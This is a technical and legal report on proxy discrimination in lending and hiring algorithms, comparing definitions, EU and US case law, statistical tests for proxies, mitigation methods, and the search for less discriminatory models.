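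The lender's postcode would fail the first part of the test, because 20% of the people it excludes belong to group B. But direct discrimination does not require an inseparable proxy. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who is not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

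The Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. It left that question to the Bulgarian court. It also held that Nikolova could bring a claim even though she was not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

By this reasoning, a manager who excludes North because they believe group A does not repay discriminates directly, and residents from group B could complain too. If a training procedure selects the postcode, there may be no such belief. Weerts and colleagues treat *CHEZ* as an example of a separate kind of direct discrimination that depends on the decision-maker's thinking, and their test does not cover that kind.

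In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) apply a similarly strict standard to single decisions. They explain a decision by finding a minimal set of facts about the applicant that guarantees that decision. The explanation is a factor in proxy discrimination if it omits the protected attribute but every real person it fits has the same value of that attribute.

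One example comes from a German credit dataset. A model rates Yahya, a male applicant, as a good risk because of five facts, including that he is single and wants to buy a car. The dataset contains no single women who want to buy a car, so the explanation fits only men. A flip test would find nothing, because the model can reach its decision without Yahya's gender.

This definition is sensitive to gaps in the data. One single woman buying a car would break the rule that links these facts to being a man. The lender's use of postcode does not meet the definition, because members of both groups live in North.

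### A credit score that predicts repayment

Now suppose the lender replaces the postcode with a credit score and approves everyone with a high score. In both groups, 90% of people with a high score and 60% of those with a low score repay. But only 40% of group A has a high score, compared with 70% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.57, far below four-fifths.

| Definition | Postcode, group-driven case | Postcode, area-driven case | Credit score |
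|---|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | No | No |
| Avery and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Datta and colleagues | Depends on thresholds | Depends on thresholds | Only with a very low threshold |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | If group affects postcode | If group affects postcode | If group affects the score and the analyst labels it a proxy |
| Counterfactual fairness | If group affects postcode | If group affects postcode | If group affects the score |
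| Weerts and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Sonna and Grastien | No | No | No |

The score predicts repayment equally well within each group, so it is not a surrogate for group membership. Its association with group membership is only 0.03 on Datta and colleagues' scale. Its use is most likely to count as proxy discrimination under the causal definitions. If discrimination left group A with less wealth, and having less wealth led to missed payments, there is a causal path from group membership to the score.

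US practice is close to the Federal Reserve's view. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) reports that nobody had yet successfully challenged credit scores for their disparate impact. One reason is that regulators have interpreted business necessity generously. Another is that lenders can credibly argue that scores give minority applicants more access to credit than other methods do.

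### What depends on the definition

Tschantz concludes that none of the definitions is clearly correct, and that "proxy discrimination" covers several related concerns, including whether an input reveals a trait, whether the model uses that input, whether it does so because of what the input reveals, and whether the group with the trait ends up worse off. The term fits better when more of these apply and when each is stronger. Tschantz doubts that researchers can find one definition to enforce, because a precise rule would either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. Auditors therefore have good reason to report each element separately, but a court still has to decide whether a particular lender broke the law.

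In Europe, whether a lender can justify its model depends largely on whether the proxy is inseparable from a protected attribute or merely correlated with it. The lender generally has no defence for using an inseparable proxy, however accurate the model is. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled against insurance premiums based on gender even though gender helps predict claims. Using a merely correlated proxy is usually treated as indirect discrimination, and the lender can argue that its use is proportionate.

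In the US, more depends on intent. After laws banned racial discrimination in lending and insurance, many firms refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. Prince and Schwarcz classify such deliberate use of a proxy as disparate treatment. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing a worker because his pension was about to vest was not in itself age discrimination. It would have been different if the employer had targeted workers with that pension status because it assumed they were older. The current federal credit rules likewise depend on whether someone used the proxy in order to discriminate.

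Prince and Schwarcz classify unintentional proxy discrimination as disparate impact, which can still be defended as a business necessity. Like Barocas and Selbst, they think this defence will usually succeed. The legal scholars Grimmelmann and Westreich would require an employer to show that its inputs explain job performance and do not merely stand in for race. Under their rule, a lender could defend using the postcode in the area-driven case but not in the group-driven one.

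Scholars also disagree about whether unintentional proxy discrimination is wrong. Prince and Schwarcz argue that some laws ban even accurate generalisations to prevent particular outcomes, such as women who report domestic abuse finding it harder to buy life insurance. The outcome is just as bad if the insurer's model produces it through a proxy. Alexander and Cole, whose view Tschantz summarises, are more hesitant. They think one purpose of these laws is to stop the open use of race or sex from reinforcing prejudice, and a proxy that nobody has noticed does not reinforce prejudice in this way.

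The definitions also require different evidence. The Federal Reserve's test requires knowing each borrower's group and whether they repaid. The Federal Reserve had to combine credit records with Social Security data to get this information, which a rejected applicant could not do. Datta and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal workings, and the causal definitions require a defensible account of how group membership shapes people's lives. A gay applicant whom a model penalises for being unmarried, in a country without same-sex marriage, may need much less evidence. The marriage law establishes the link between marital status and sexual orientation, and rerunning the application with "married" in place of "single" could show that the model used marital status.

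## Finding proxies and reducing what they reveal

A lender has to find proxies before it can judge whether its model discriminates through them. It can measure proxy capacity, which is how well an input reveals a protected attribute, from its records alone. To show proxy use, someone must also examine the model or experiment with it. The checks that lenders describe mostly measure capacity, usually for one input at a time.

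### How lenders screen inputs

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists who work on US lending. At most lenders, a reviewer first reads through the list of inputs, removes protected attributes and asks whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Analysts then look for inputs that correlate strongly with a protected attribute. According to a former regulator, institutions often keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those with a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

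Nobody has settled how strong a correlation should put an input on the red list. Interviewees said regulators had given little concrete guidance on fairness testing in general, and one engineer doubted they had ever seen two institutions do it exactly the same way.

Many lenders keep data on race and sex away from the people who build their models, so a separate team has to check the models for bias. One lender gives its developers an automated tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it because, a lawyer there explained, someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information. The separate team often has only BISG estimates of race, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that such estimates can hide real disparities or create false ones.

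Black and colleagues interviewed no one from smaller lenders, and some interviewees may have described their employers' practices too favourably. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its rules, but lenders screen inputs mainly to avoid disparate treatment, which the rules still forbid.

New York's financial regulator requires insurers to show that their inputs do not serve as proxies that may lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* suggests that they could do so by comparing each input's weight with and without the protected attribute in the model, as in Colorado's draft regulation.

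### Correlation, mutual information and prediction

The simplest measure of proxy capacity is correlation, which shows how closely an input and the protected attribute follow a straight line. It is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 or −1 when the relationship is perfectly linear. Mutual information measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the protected attribute, so it can also detect curved or irregular relationships.

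An analyst can also train a model to predict the attribute and see how well it does. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed judging such a model by its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups:

BER = ½ × [ P(guess B | person is in A) + P(guess A | person is in B) ]

Random guessing has a balanced error rate of 0.5. So does guessing that everyone belongs to the larger group, even if that guess is right for 95% of people.

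Feldman and colleagues proved that this measure is linked to the four-fifths rule. The large employer in the earlier example selects 50% of men and 35% of women. Guessing that everyone it selected is a man and everyone it rejected is a woman would be wrong for 50% of men and 35% of women, a balanced error rate of 0.425. In general, if a model selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and fails the four-fifths rule, someone can guess group membership from its decisions with a balanced error rate below ½ − β/8.

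The analyst can therefore rule out some disparities before anyone builds the hiring model. If β is 0.35, the limit is 0.456. If even the best possible predictor of sex has a higher error rate than that, no model with the same inputs can both select at least 35% of women and fail the four-fifths rule. The test is harder to pass when the employer is more selective. If β is 0.04, the limit is 0.495, so the inputs would have to reveal almost nothing about sex. The test also needs a good predictor, because a poor one would make the inputs look safer than they are.

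### Rare but revealing values

These measures describe an input's average relationship with the attribute, so they can miss a value that is rare but very revealing. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 belong to group A. One input records whether an applicant is a member of a small credit union. Of the 100 applicants who are members, 95 belong to group A.

The correlation between credit union membership and group A is 0.19, and knowing who is a member removes less than 3% of the uncertainty about who is in the group. Predicting the group from membership gives an AUC of 0.52 and a balanced error rate of 0.48, barely better than guessing, because 1,905 people in group A are not members. But if the lender's model deducts points from members, 95% of the people who lose points will belong to group A.

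Census data show the same problem. Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for a widely used dataset of 48,842 Americans, on a scale where 1 means two inputs are interchangeable. A person's relationship to the head of the household scored 0.271 for sex, even though the values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly. The score is low because other values, such as "own child", reveal little. Weerts and colleagues therefore recommend also checking a table of how often each pair of values occurs together.

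Sharma tested each country of origin separately in the same data. Mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander was more than four times as high for the United States as for China. Yet 97.5% of the 122 people from China belonged to that group, compared with 1% of the 43,832 people from the United States. The United States scored higher because it divides the whole dataset, while China applies to only a few records.

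### The distributional proxy test

Sharma proposed a test that looks for an input's most revealing value. The lender Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research. The test divides an input's values into regions, such as ten equal-sized bands of income, and finds the share of people in each region who belong to the group. It flags the input as a proxy if

maximum over regions R of P(person is in the group | input is in R) ≥ T

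where T is a threshold that depends on the group's overall share of the data, π, and the strength of evidence required, B:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If a group makes up 20% of applicants, the odds that a randomly chosen applicant belongs to it are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Evidence of strength 19 multiplies these odds by 19, to 4.75, which is a probability of 4.75 / 5.75, or 0.83. Sharma prefers this formula to a fixed threshold of 0.95 because, as the table shows, the fixed threshold would require much stronger evidence for small groups.

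| Group's share of the data (π) | T when B = 19 | Strength of evidence needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 76 |
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 614 |

The credit union would fail this test, since 95% of its members belong to group A and the threshold is 0.83.

Sharma compared the test with other measures on 10,000 simulated records, 20% of them from the group. One input rose steadily with the probability of belonging to the group. Another had a "local pocket", a band just below the average that contained a tenth of all records and most of the group's concentration. A third was a yes-or-no fact true of 1% of records. The table shows the results when the simulated evidence was strongest (B = 100).

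| Simulated input | Largest group share in any region | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The comparison somewhat understates how well prediction-based tests work. For the first two inputs, Sharma calculated AUC by ranking people by the input's raw value, which cannot single out a band in the middle. A model fitted to the same data could learn where the band is, and its AUC would be about 0.74. The rare value is better evidence for the new test, because even a well-fitted model would have an AUC of only about 0.52.

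An analyst using the test must choose the size of the regions. If each region contains one person, some region will always consist entirely of group members, and every input will fail. Regions that are too large will hide small pockets of group members. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval for each region, so that a few unusual records do not make an input fail.

Choosing B is harder, because neither law nor statistics supplies a correct value. Sharma suggests looking at how much evidence there is in inputs that people already accept, such as credit scores. This would give lenders a consistent standard, but it would depend on the assumption that current practice is acceptable.

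Adjusting the threshold for small groups has a drawback too. In the census data, 0.8% of people were recorded as "other" race, so the threshold for B = 19 was only about 0.14. The test flagged being from Ecuador as a proxy, although 73% of the people from Ecuador were not in that group. A model that penalised people from Ecuador would mostly harm people outside the group the test was meant to protect.

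If the lender has only estimates of group membership, proxies will look weaker than they are. Suppose the estimated probability averages 0.9 for people in the group and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where 95% of people belong to the group will appear to have a share of only 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86). Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This correction fails if the lender uses BISG to test postcodes, because BISG itself uses addresses to estimate group membership.

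### Deleting or altering a proxy

Lenders usually delete an input they consider a proxy. This is easy to explain to a regulator, but it discards whatever the input legitimately predicts, and the model may use other proxies instead. Sometimes a lender can keep part of the input. The length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals their age, since nobody aged 25 has a 40-year history. Sharma points out that a lender could cap the recorded length of credit histories, so the input still distinguishes new borrowers from experienced ones but reveals less about age.

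Feldman and colleagues developed a more general repair, which gives both groups the same distribution of values while preserving each person's rank within their group. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so each gets 625. An analyst can preserve more accuracy by making a partial repair, such as moving each score halfway to its new value.

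The repair makes it impossible to tell anyone's sex from the score. But a woman who scored 500 gets about 438, while a man who scored the same gets 625. The organisation has to know each applicant's sex to make this change, and it treats two people with equal scores differently because of sex, which is hard to reconcile with *Manhart*. Feldman and colleagues note that the repair could rank people within groups defined by something other than sex. Texas, for example, guaranteed university admission to the top 10% of students at each high school, and the school a student attends correlates with race.

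The method works only for inputs with a natural order, so it cannot repair a postcode. It also repairs each input separately. If high earners tend to have large debts in one group but not in the other, income and debt together could still reveal a person's group after the repair.

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the data. The developer trains two models together. One predicts repayment, and the other, called the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output or internal calculations. Training adjusts the first model to reduce

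error in predicting repayment − λ × adversary's error in predicting the attribute

so it improves when its own predictions get better or the adversary's get worse. A larger λ gives more weight to hiding the attribute. The developer needs to know the group of each person in the training data, but not of new applicants.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used this approach on models designed to work with many tables of data. To check the result, the researchers trained a separate model to recover the protected attribute from the first model's internal calculations. At a high value of λ, the separate model's AUC was 0.542, close to random guessing. This is good evidence that little information about the attribute remained on average, but it doesn't rule out a rare, revealing pattern. The credit union in the earlier example has such a pattern, and the AUC there is only 0.52.

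An engineer told Black and colleagues that adversarial methods had worked much better at their firm than the usual approach of dropping one input at a time and retraining the model. But many lenders avoid such methods because they think any use of protected attributes to build a model could be disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree, though the law is unsettled.

### Adjusting an input with other inputs

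Sharma also proposes an "adjuster" that keeps the proxy but adds a correction to it:

adjusted input = original input + correction based on the person's other inputs

The training procedure chooses corrections that reduce the group's largest share in any region, with a penalty for corrections that are too big. As in adversarial training, the lender needs to know people's groups only during training.

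Sharma tried this on 2018 Californian census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The lowest levels of education partly revealed who belonged to the census category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of people. The table shows how much evidence of belonging to that category the education input carried after each change, and how much keeping the changed input raised the model's AUC compared with deleting it.

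| Education input | Strength of evidence | Increase in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.16 | 0.0102 |
| With random noise | 2.61 | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 1.45 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted by decision trees | 1.38 | 0.0077 |

The adjusters removed most of the evidence while keeping about three quarters of the gain in AUC. Random noise removed much less evidence and lost nearly all of the gain. However, education was a weak proxy. It failed the test only because Sharma set B at 3 for this experiment, which gave a threshold of 0.28. With B = 19, the threshold would have been 0.72 and education would have passed without adjustment. There was also little AUC to preserve, since deleting education altogether lowered it only from 0.896 to 0.887.

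A more basic weakness is that the correction depends only on inputs the lender's model also receives, so a sufficiently flexible model could work out the correction and subtract it. The adjusted input reveals less about group membership by itself, but all the inputs together reveal as much as before. The adjuster also uses the other inputs to infer something about group membership, so it relies on them as proxies.

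### Inputs that reveal a trait together

Inputs that each pass a test can still reveal a protected attribute when combined. Each of the earlier yes-or-no facts is true of 60% of group A and 40% of everyone else, so its strength of evidence is only 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, far below 19. But if eight unrelated facts of this kind are all true of an applicant, their combined strength is 1.5⁸, or about 26.

Location data are an extreme case. Weerts and colleagues note that some advertising technologies can locate a phone to the nearest metre. Latitude or longitude alone reveals little about a person, but together they can show whether someone is in the men's or the women's toilets, or in a mosque. An advertising model trained to maximise clicks could respond to these differences without anyone intending it to.

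The analyst can look for joint proxies by predicting the attribute from all the inputs together, as Feldman and colleagues did. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model that the organisation will use for its decisions, because a simpler one may miss combinations that the organisation's model can find. The analyst can also use search algorithms to look for small subgroups in which some combination of inputs is especially revealing, but trying more combinations produces more false alarms. An analyst who checks 200 inputs, each divided into ten regions, for seven groups makes 14,000 comparisons. A significance test at the 5% level would flag about 700 of them even if no input were related to any group.

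A lender that finds a joint proxy still has to decide what to do about it. If creditworthiness differs between groups, the combination of inputs that best predicts repayment will usually reveal something about group membership too. Sharma would leave joint proxies to disparate-impact testing, but since the CFPB's rule change, US lenders have had less legal reason to do that testing for loans other than mortgages.

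### Testing whether the model uses a proxy

High proxy capacity shows only that a model could recover the attribute. The most direct way to test whether the model uses a suspected proxy is to change the proxy and run the model again. The lender could record the 100 credit union members as non-members and compare their new scores with the originals. If no score changes, the model does not use credit union membership for these applicants. For a numerical input such as income, Weerts and colleagues suggest plotting one person's score across the full range of possible values, which can reveal a penalty that applies only in part of the range.

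This works less well for joint proxies, because the analyst has to know what to change. It is easier to delete the word "women's" from a résumé than to rewrite the whole résumé as a man would have written it. Adler and colleagues instead obscure everything in the data from which an algorithm can infer the attribute, then measure how much the model's accuracy falls. According to Datta and colleagues, this method does not require access to the model's internals, but it assumes that the chosen algorithm can learn how the inputs relate to the attribute.

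Datta and colleagues applied their definition of proxy use to a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained it on the census data after removing sex. Its first question was about the person's relationship to the head of the household, which revealed sex and strongly affected the result. Their repair program then searched for the part of the tree it could replace with a constant with the least loss of accuracy. It replaced a question about education further down the tree. The first question stayed in place but had much less influence on the result.

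This method needs full access to the model, and it can miss many different steps that each have little influence but together have a lot. Some of the steps it does find may be acceptable. In a model trained on Japanese credit data, the step most associated with gender checked whether the applicant was unemployed, which a lender could defend as relevant to repayment.

Sonna and Grastien's program explains a single decision by dropping facts until those left are just enough to guarantee it. Dropping facts in a different order can produce a different explanation, so Sonna and Grastien call a decision biased only if every possible explanation involves the protected attribute or fits people from only one group. They have demonstrated the method only on small examples so far.

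For neural networks, researchers often use attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels in a photograph where a slight change would most affect the output. Weerts and colleagues warn that a map highlighting a person's face does not show whether the model responded to skin colour or to something else about the face. To find out, the analyst would need photographs that differ only in skin colour.

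Researchers can also train a probe, a small model that predicts the protected attribute from a neural network's internal calculations, as in the check on adversarial training above. A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the attribute, but the network may not use it to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter that information and see if the output changes.

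Testing a model's internal calculations can give a different result from testing its outputs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave Google's language model Gemma-3-12B pairs of mortgage applications with the same credit profile but a typically Black or typically white name. The paper found that the model did not use the race suggested by the names in its decisions, but it also reports hidden bias inside the model that can affect those decisions. A lender that tested only the outputs would have missed this bias, and one that relied only on a probe might have wrongly concluded that the model was already treating Black applicants worse.

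## Choosing a less discriminatory model

A lender can train many models and compare their results instead of repairing a single model. Usually many of the models are about equally accurate but approve different people, and some have much less disparate impact than others. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 50 of the women would repay. The lender has trained two models.

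| | Model A, men | Model A, women | Model B, men | Model B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 56 | 34 | 50 | 40 |
| Approved, would default | 14 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, would repay | 4 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, would default | 26 | 44 | 30 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 70% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Models A and B each classify 160 of the 200 applicants correctly. With either model, the lender makes 110 loans, of which 20 default, so it has no financial reason to prefer one. But the impact ratio for women is 0.57 with Model A and 0.83 with Model B. The models differ in which applicants their 40 mistakes affect. Model A refuses 16 women who would repay but only 4 men who would.

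*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that models with the same error rate can distribute their errors over the population in many ways. When a model makes few errors, there are fewer ways to redistribute them.

Multiplicity also means that some people's results depend on an arbitrary choice between models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often this could happen in a German credit dataset. If a lender accepted any set of decisions within two percentage points of the best achievable accuracy, a randomly chosen set would reverse 12% of the best model's decisions. Staff who make the final decision might cancel out such differences. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested this, and describes a college admissions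 experiment that randomly varies which of two equally accurate models provides the score a reviewer sees.

### Running a search

A lender can look for its own Model B in four steps:

1. It trains many candidates. It can vary the inputs, the model's settings, the sample of past borrowers, or the random seed, a number that determines the computer's random choices during training.
2. It keeps the candidates that meet its business goal, such as accuracy within half a percentage point of the best.
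3. It compares the groups' selection rates on data it did not use for training, and picks the model with the smallest gap.
4. It measures that model again on fresh data.

The last step matters because theselected model's low measured gap is partly due to chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will then be only about 5 points.

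The lender can also try different types of model. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* as a first step for organisations that lack the resources for extensive tuning. The group, mostly from the National Fair Housing Alliance, also reports that an earlier method it applied to mortgage models reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% without making the models less accurate.

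The lending platform Upstart let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted the training settings. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor found models with less disparate impact that performed about as well as the original.

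Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested simpler searches on census data, using models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They retrained each type of model on new random samples of the data or with new seeds, then repeatedly picked the model with the lowest disparity out of 100. The table compares the chosen model with the average candidate on fresh data. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

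| Type of model and what varied | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, samples | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

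The reductions were real but mostly small. In the German credit data, which have only 1,000 records and a small initial gap, the same searches produced no significant reduction.

Dai and colleagues reduced the selection-rate gap much further by considering every possible list of approvals and refusals, including lists that no ordinary training procedure would produce. They could eliminate the gap while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy in the German data and in a large health dataset, and slightly more than two points in the census data. A list chosen at random from those with acceptable accuracy usually had a much larger gap, so they conclude that developers should deliberately search for less discriminatory options.

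These figures are a best case. The method turns the least certain approvals in the favoured group into refusals, and the least certain refusals in the other group into approvals. This amounts to giving each group its own threshold, which a US employer generally cannot legally do.

### A duty to search

In US law, the applicant usually has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, at the third step of a disparate-impact case. Black and colleagues would also require the company to show, at the second step, that it made a reasonable search for one before adopting its model. They argue that a model can hardly be "necessary" if the company could have found an equally accurate one with less disparate impact. Unlike a rejected applicant, the company also has the data and computers to do the search, and its developers already compare many candidate models for accuracy.

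They find some support in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. The Supreme Court described the separate third step in *Albemarle* (1975), but did not expressly reject *Lorillard*. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, an employer's validation study was to include a reasonable search for alternatives.

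No court had addressed the proposed duty for algorithms when Black, Koepke and colleagues published *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), the longer version of their argument. Regulatory support for the duty has since weakened. The EEOC voted against the Guidelines, and the CFPB, which had encouraged lenders to search for less discriminatory models, changed its rule.

A duty could also create evidence against companies. Black and colleagues suggest that a court might count a company's rejection of a less discriminatory model against it. But in the census experiment, the model that looked best during the search often did not have the smallest gap on new data. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing companies merely for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory.

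### What counts as an alternative

A court cannot identify a better model by comparing two models on recorded data alone. Laufer and colleagues give the absurd example of a rejected applicant who proposes approving everyone who repaid in the lender's old files, plus everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity among the new applicants, but no lender could use it. A complex neural network that has memorised the records has the same problem, though less obviously.

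They propose that an alternative model should count only if the court can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants and to produce significantly less disparity. To judge this, the court could compare the complexity of the two models.

Another difficulty is that evidence of a less discriminatory model may appear only after deployment. Suppose two models look the same during development and the lender picks one at random. A year later, data on new applicants show that the other would have had less disparate impact. Laufer and colleagues think a court should use the data available before deployment to decide whether the lender did wrong. The court has reason to use all the data when deciding which model the lender should use from now on.

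They also proved how accurate a model can be before equal selection rates necessarily reduce its accuracy. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, their result becomes

highest accuracy with equal selection rates = 1 − (smaller group's share of applicants × difference in base rates)

In the example, a perfect model would approve 60 men and 50 women. To equalise the selection rates, the lender would have to change ten correct decisions, which would lower accuracy to 1 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 95%. Since Models A and B are 80% accurate, some equally accurate set of decisions has no disparity. A lender therefore cannot defend Model A just by pointing out that men and women repay at different rates.

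However, the lender may not be able to identify that set of decisions from its inputs, because doing so might require knowing who will repay. The result refutes the argument that no alternative could exist, but does not show that a practical one does.

Laufer and colleagues also showed that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. But a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that comes very close to it. If the law required an alternative to be better by some minimum margin, the difficulty of finding the best model would rarely matter.

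### When to stop

Critics of a duty to search object that a lender could always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. The lender first decides how small an expected reduction in the selection-rate gap would no longer justify the cost of another model. After each model, it calculates

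limit on expected gain = limit on the chance that the next model is better × largest possible improvement

After t models (for t of at least 2), the first factor is

1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where the 20 comes from allowing the limit to fail in 5% of searches. Without further assumptions, the largest possible improvement is the smallest gap so far, because the next model could at best have no gap. The table shows the limits if the smallest gap is 10 percentage points.

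| Models trained | Limit on the chance that the next is better | Limit on expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

After 100 models, the average chance that the next will be the best is about 1%, since each of the 101 is equally likely to be the best. The limit is higher because it has to allow for an unlucky start and for a lender that decides when to stop based on the results.

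Hays and colleagues tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data. They trained about four million models on samples of 3,000 records, for an estimated $165. Disparities between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20% among models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, training another reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Developers following the rule would typically train tens more models than necessary. Lenders with millions of records would pay more per model and might find less variation.

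The guarantee did not always hold in these tests. For random forests on the employment data, the limit was too low at some point in 38% of searches, not the intended 5%. The rule assumes that measurement errors on limited data follow a regular pattern, and Hays and colleagues attribute the violation of this assumption to their simulated setup. They may be right, but a court should want evidence that the assumption holds for the lender's own data.

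The rule also covers only repeated use of one training procedure. A lender could meet it with 1,000 models that all predict the wrong label or all include the same unnecessary proxy.

### How much accuracy to give up

Under the stopping rule, the lender decides how much a reduction in disparity is worth. An outsider can estimate that value from when the lender stopped, so a court can at least criticise it.

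The law does not settle how much accuracy a company must give up. Black and colleagues report that some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has used "comparably effective". The federal housing department has explicitly rejected the "equally effective" standard for housing. In *Lorillard*, the court said that avoiding extra administrative costs does not justify a discriminatory practice. In cases against the car lenders Honda and Toyota, the CFPB identified alternatives that would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue.

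A company can also influence which models qualify as less discriminatory alternatives by how it defines performance. If an alternative must match the original model's accuracy, false positive rate and profit, fewer will qualify. Black and colleagues would make the company justify each requirement instead of having courts defer to it.

Dai and colleagues advise companies to set the limit on accuracy loss as high as they can accept when they search, because the number of candidate models grows very quickly with the limit. But in large datasets, almost all of those models lose nearly as much accuracy as the limit allows. A lender that allows a loss of two percentage points should expect to lose about two points if it picks one of these models at random, which is about 2,000 more wrong decisions per 100,000 applicants.

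### Using a protected attribute only in training

A search by random retraining leaves much to chance. The developer can instead add a penalty for disparity, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × (men's average score − women's average score)²

As in adversarial training, only the training procedure uses people's sex, so the finished model passes every flip test. It also avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment, which is using the attribute at decision time. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) argues that such methods often bring the attribute back in a worse form.

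Lipton and colleagues start with the most accurate way to equalise selection rates. The lender approves the refused women who are most likely to repay and refuses the approved men who are least likely to. This gives each sex its own threshold but keeps everyone's rank within their group. A model that does not receive sex as an input has to rely on proxies. If the other inputs reveal sex perfectly, a flexible enough model can reconstruct it and apply the two thresholds. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat that model more leniently than one that uses sex directly. If the inputs reveal sex only partly, the model will favour people whose inputs are typical of women.

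A simulation of 2,000 job applicants illustrates the second case. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring, and women had longer hair on average. A method that used gender only during training nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and helped some long-haired men with less experience.

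A more realistic test used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science, with a quarter of the admitted women's labels changed to rejections to simulate past discrimination. The other inputs predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The training-only method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose records resembled men's.

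They also compared impact ratios on public datasets. The last column shows what group-specific thresholds achieved at the same accuracy as the training-only method.

| What the model predicts, and the attribute | No adjustment | Attribute used only in training | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Credit default, by gender | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
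| Employees leaving, by marital status | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customers leaving, by marital status | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Response to marketing, by marital status | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the method can create bad incentives. If an admissions model rewards applicants in human-computer interaction because more women have chosen that field, it puts women in machine learning at a disadvantage. This could discourage women from entering the fields where they are least represented.

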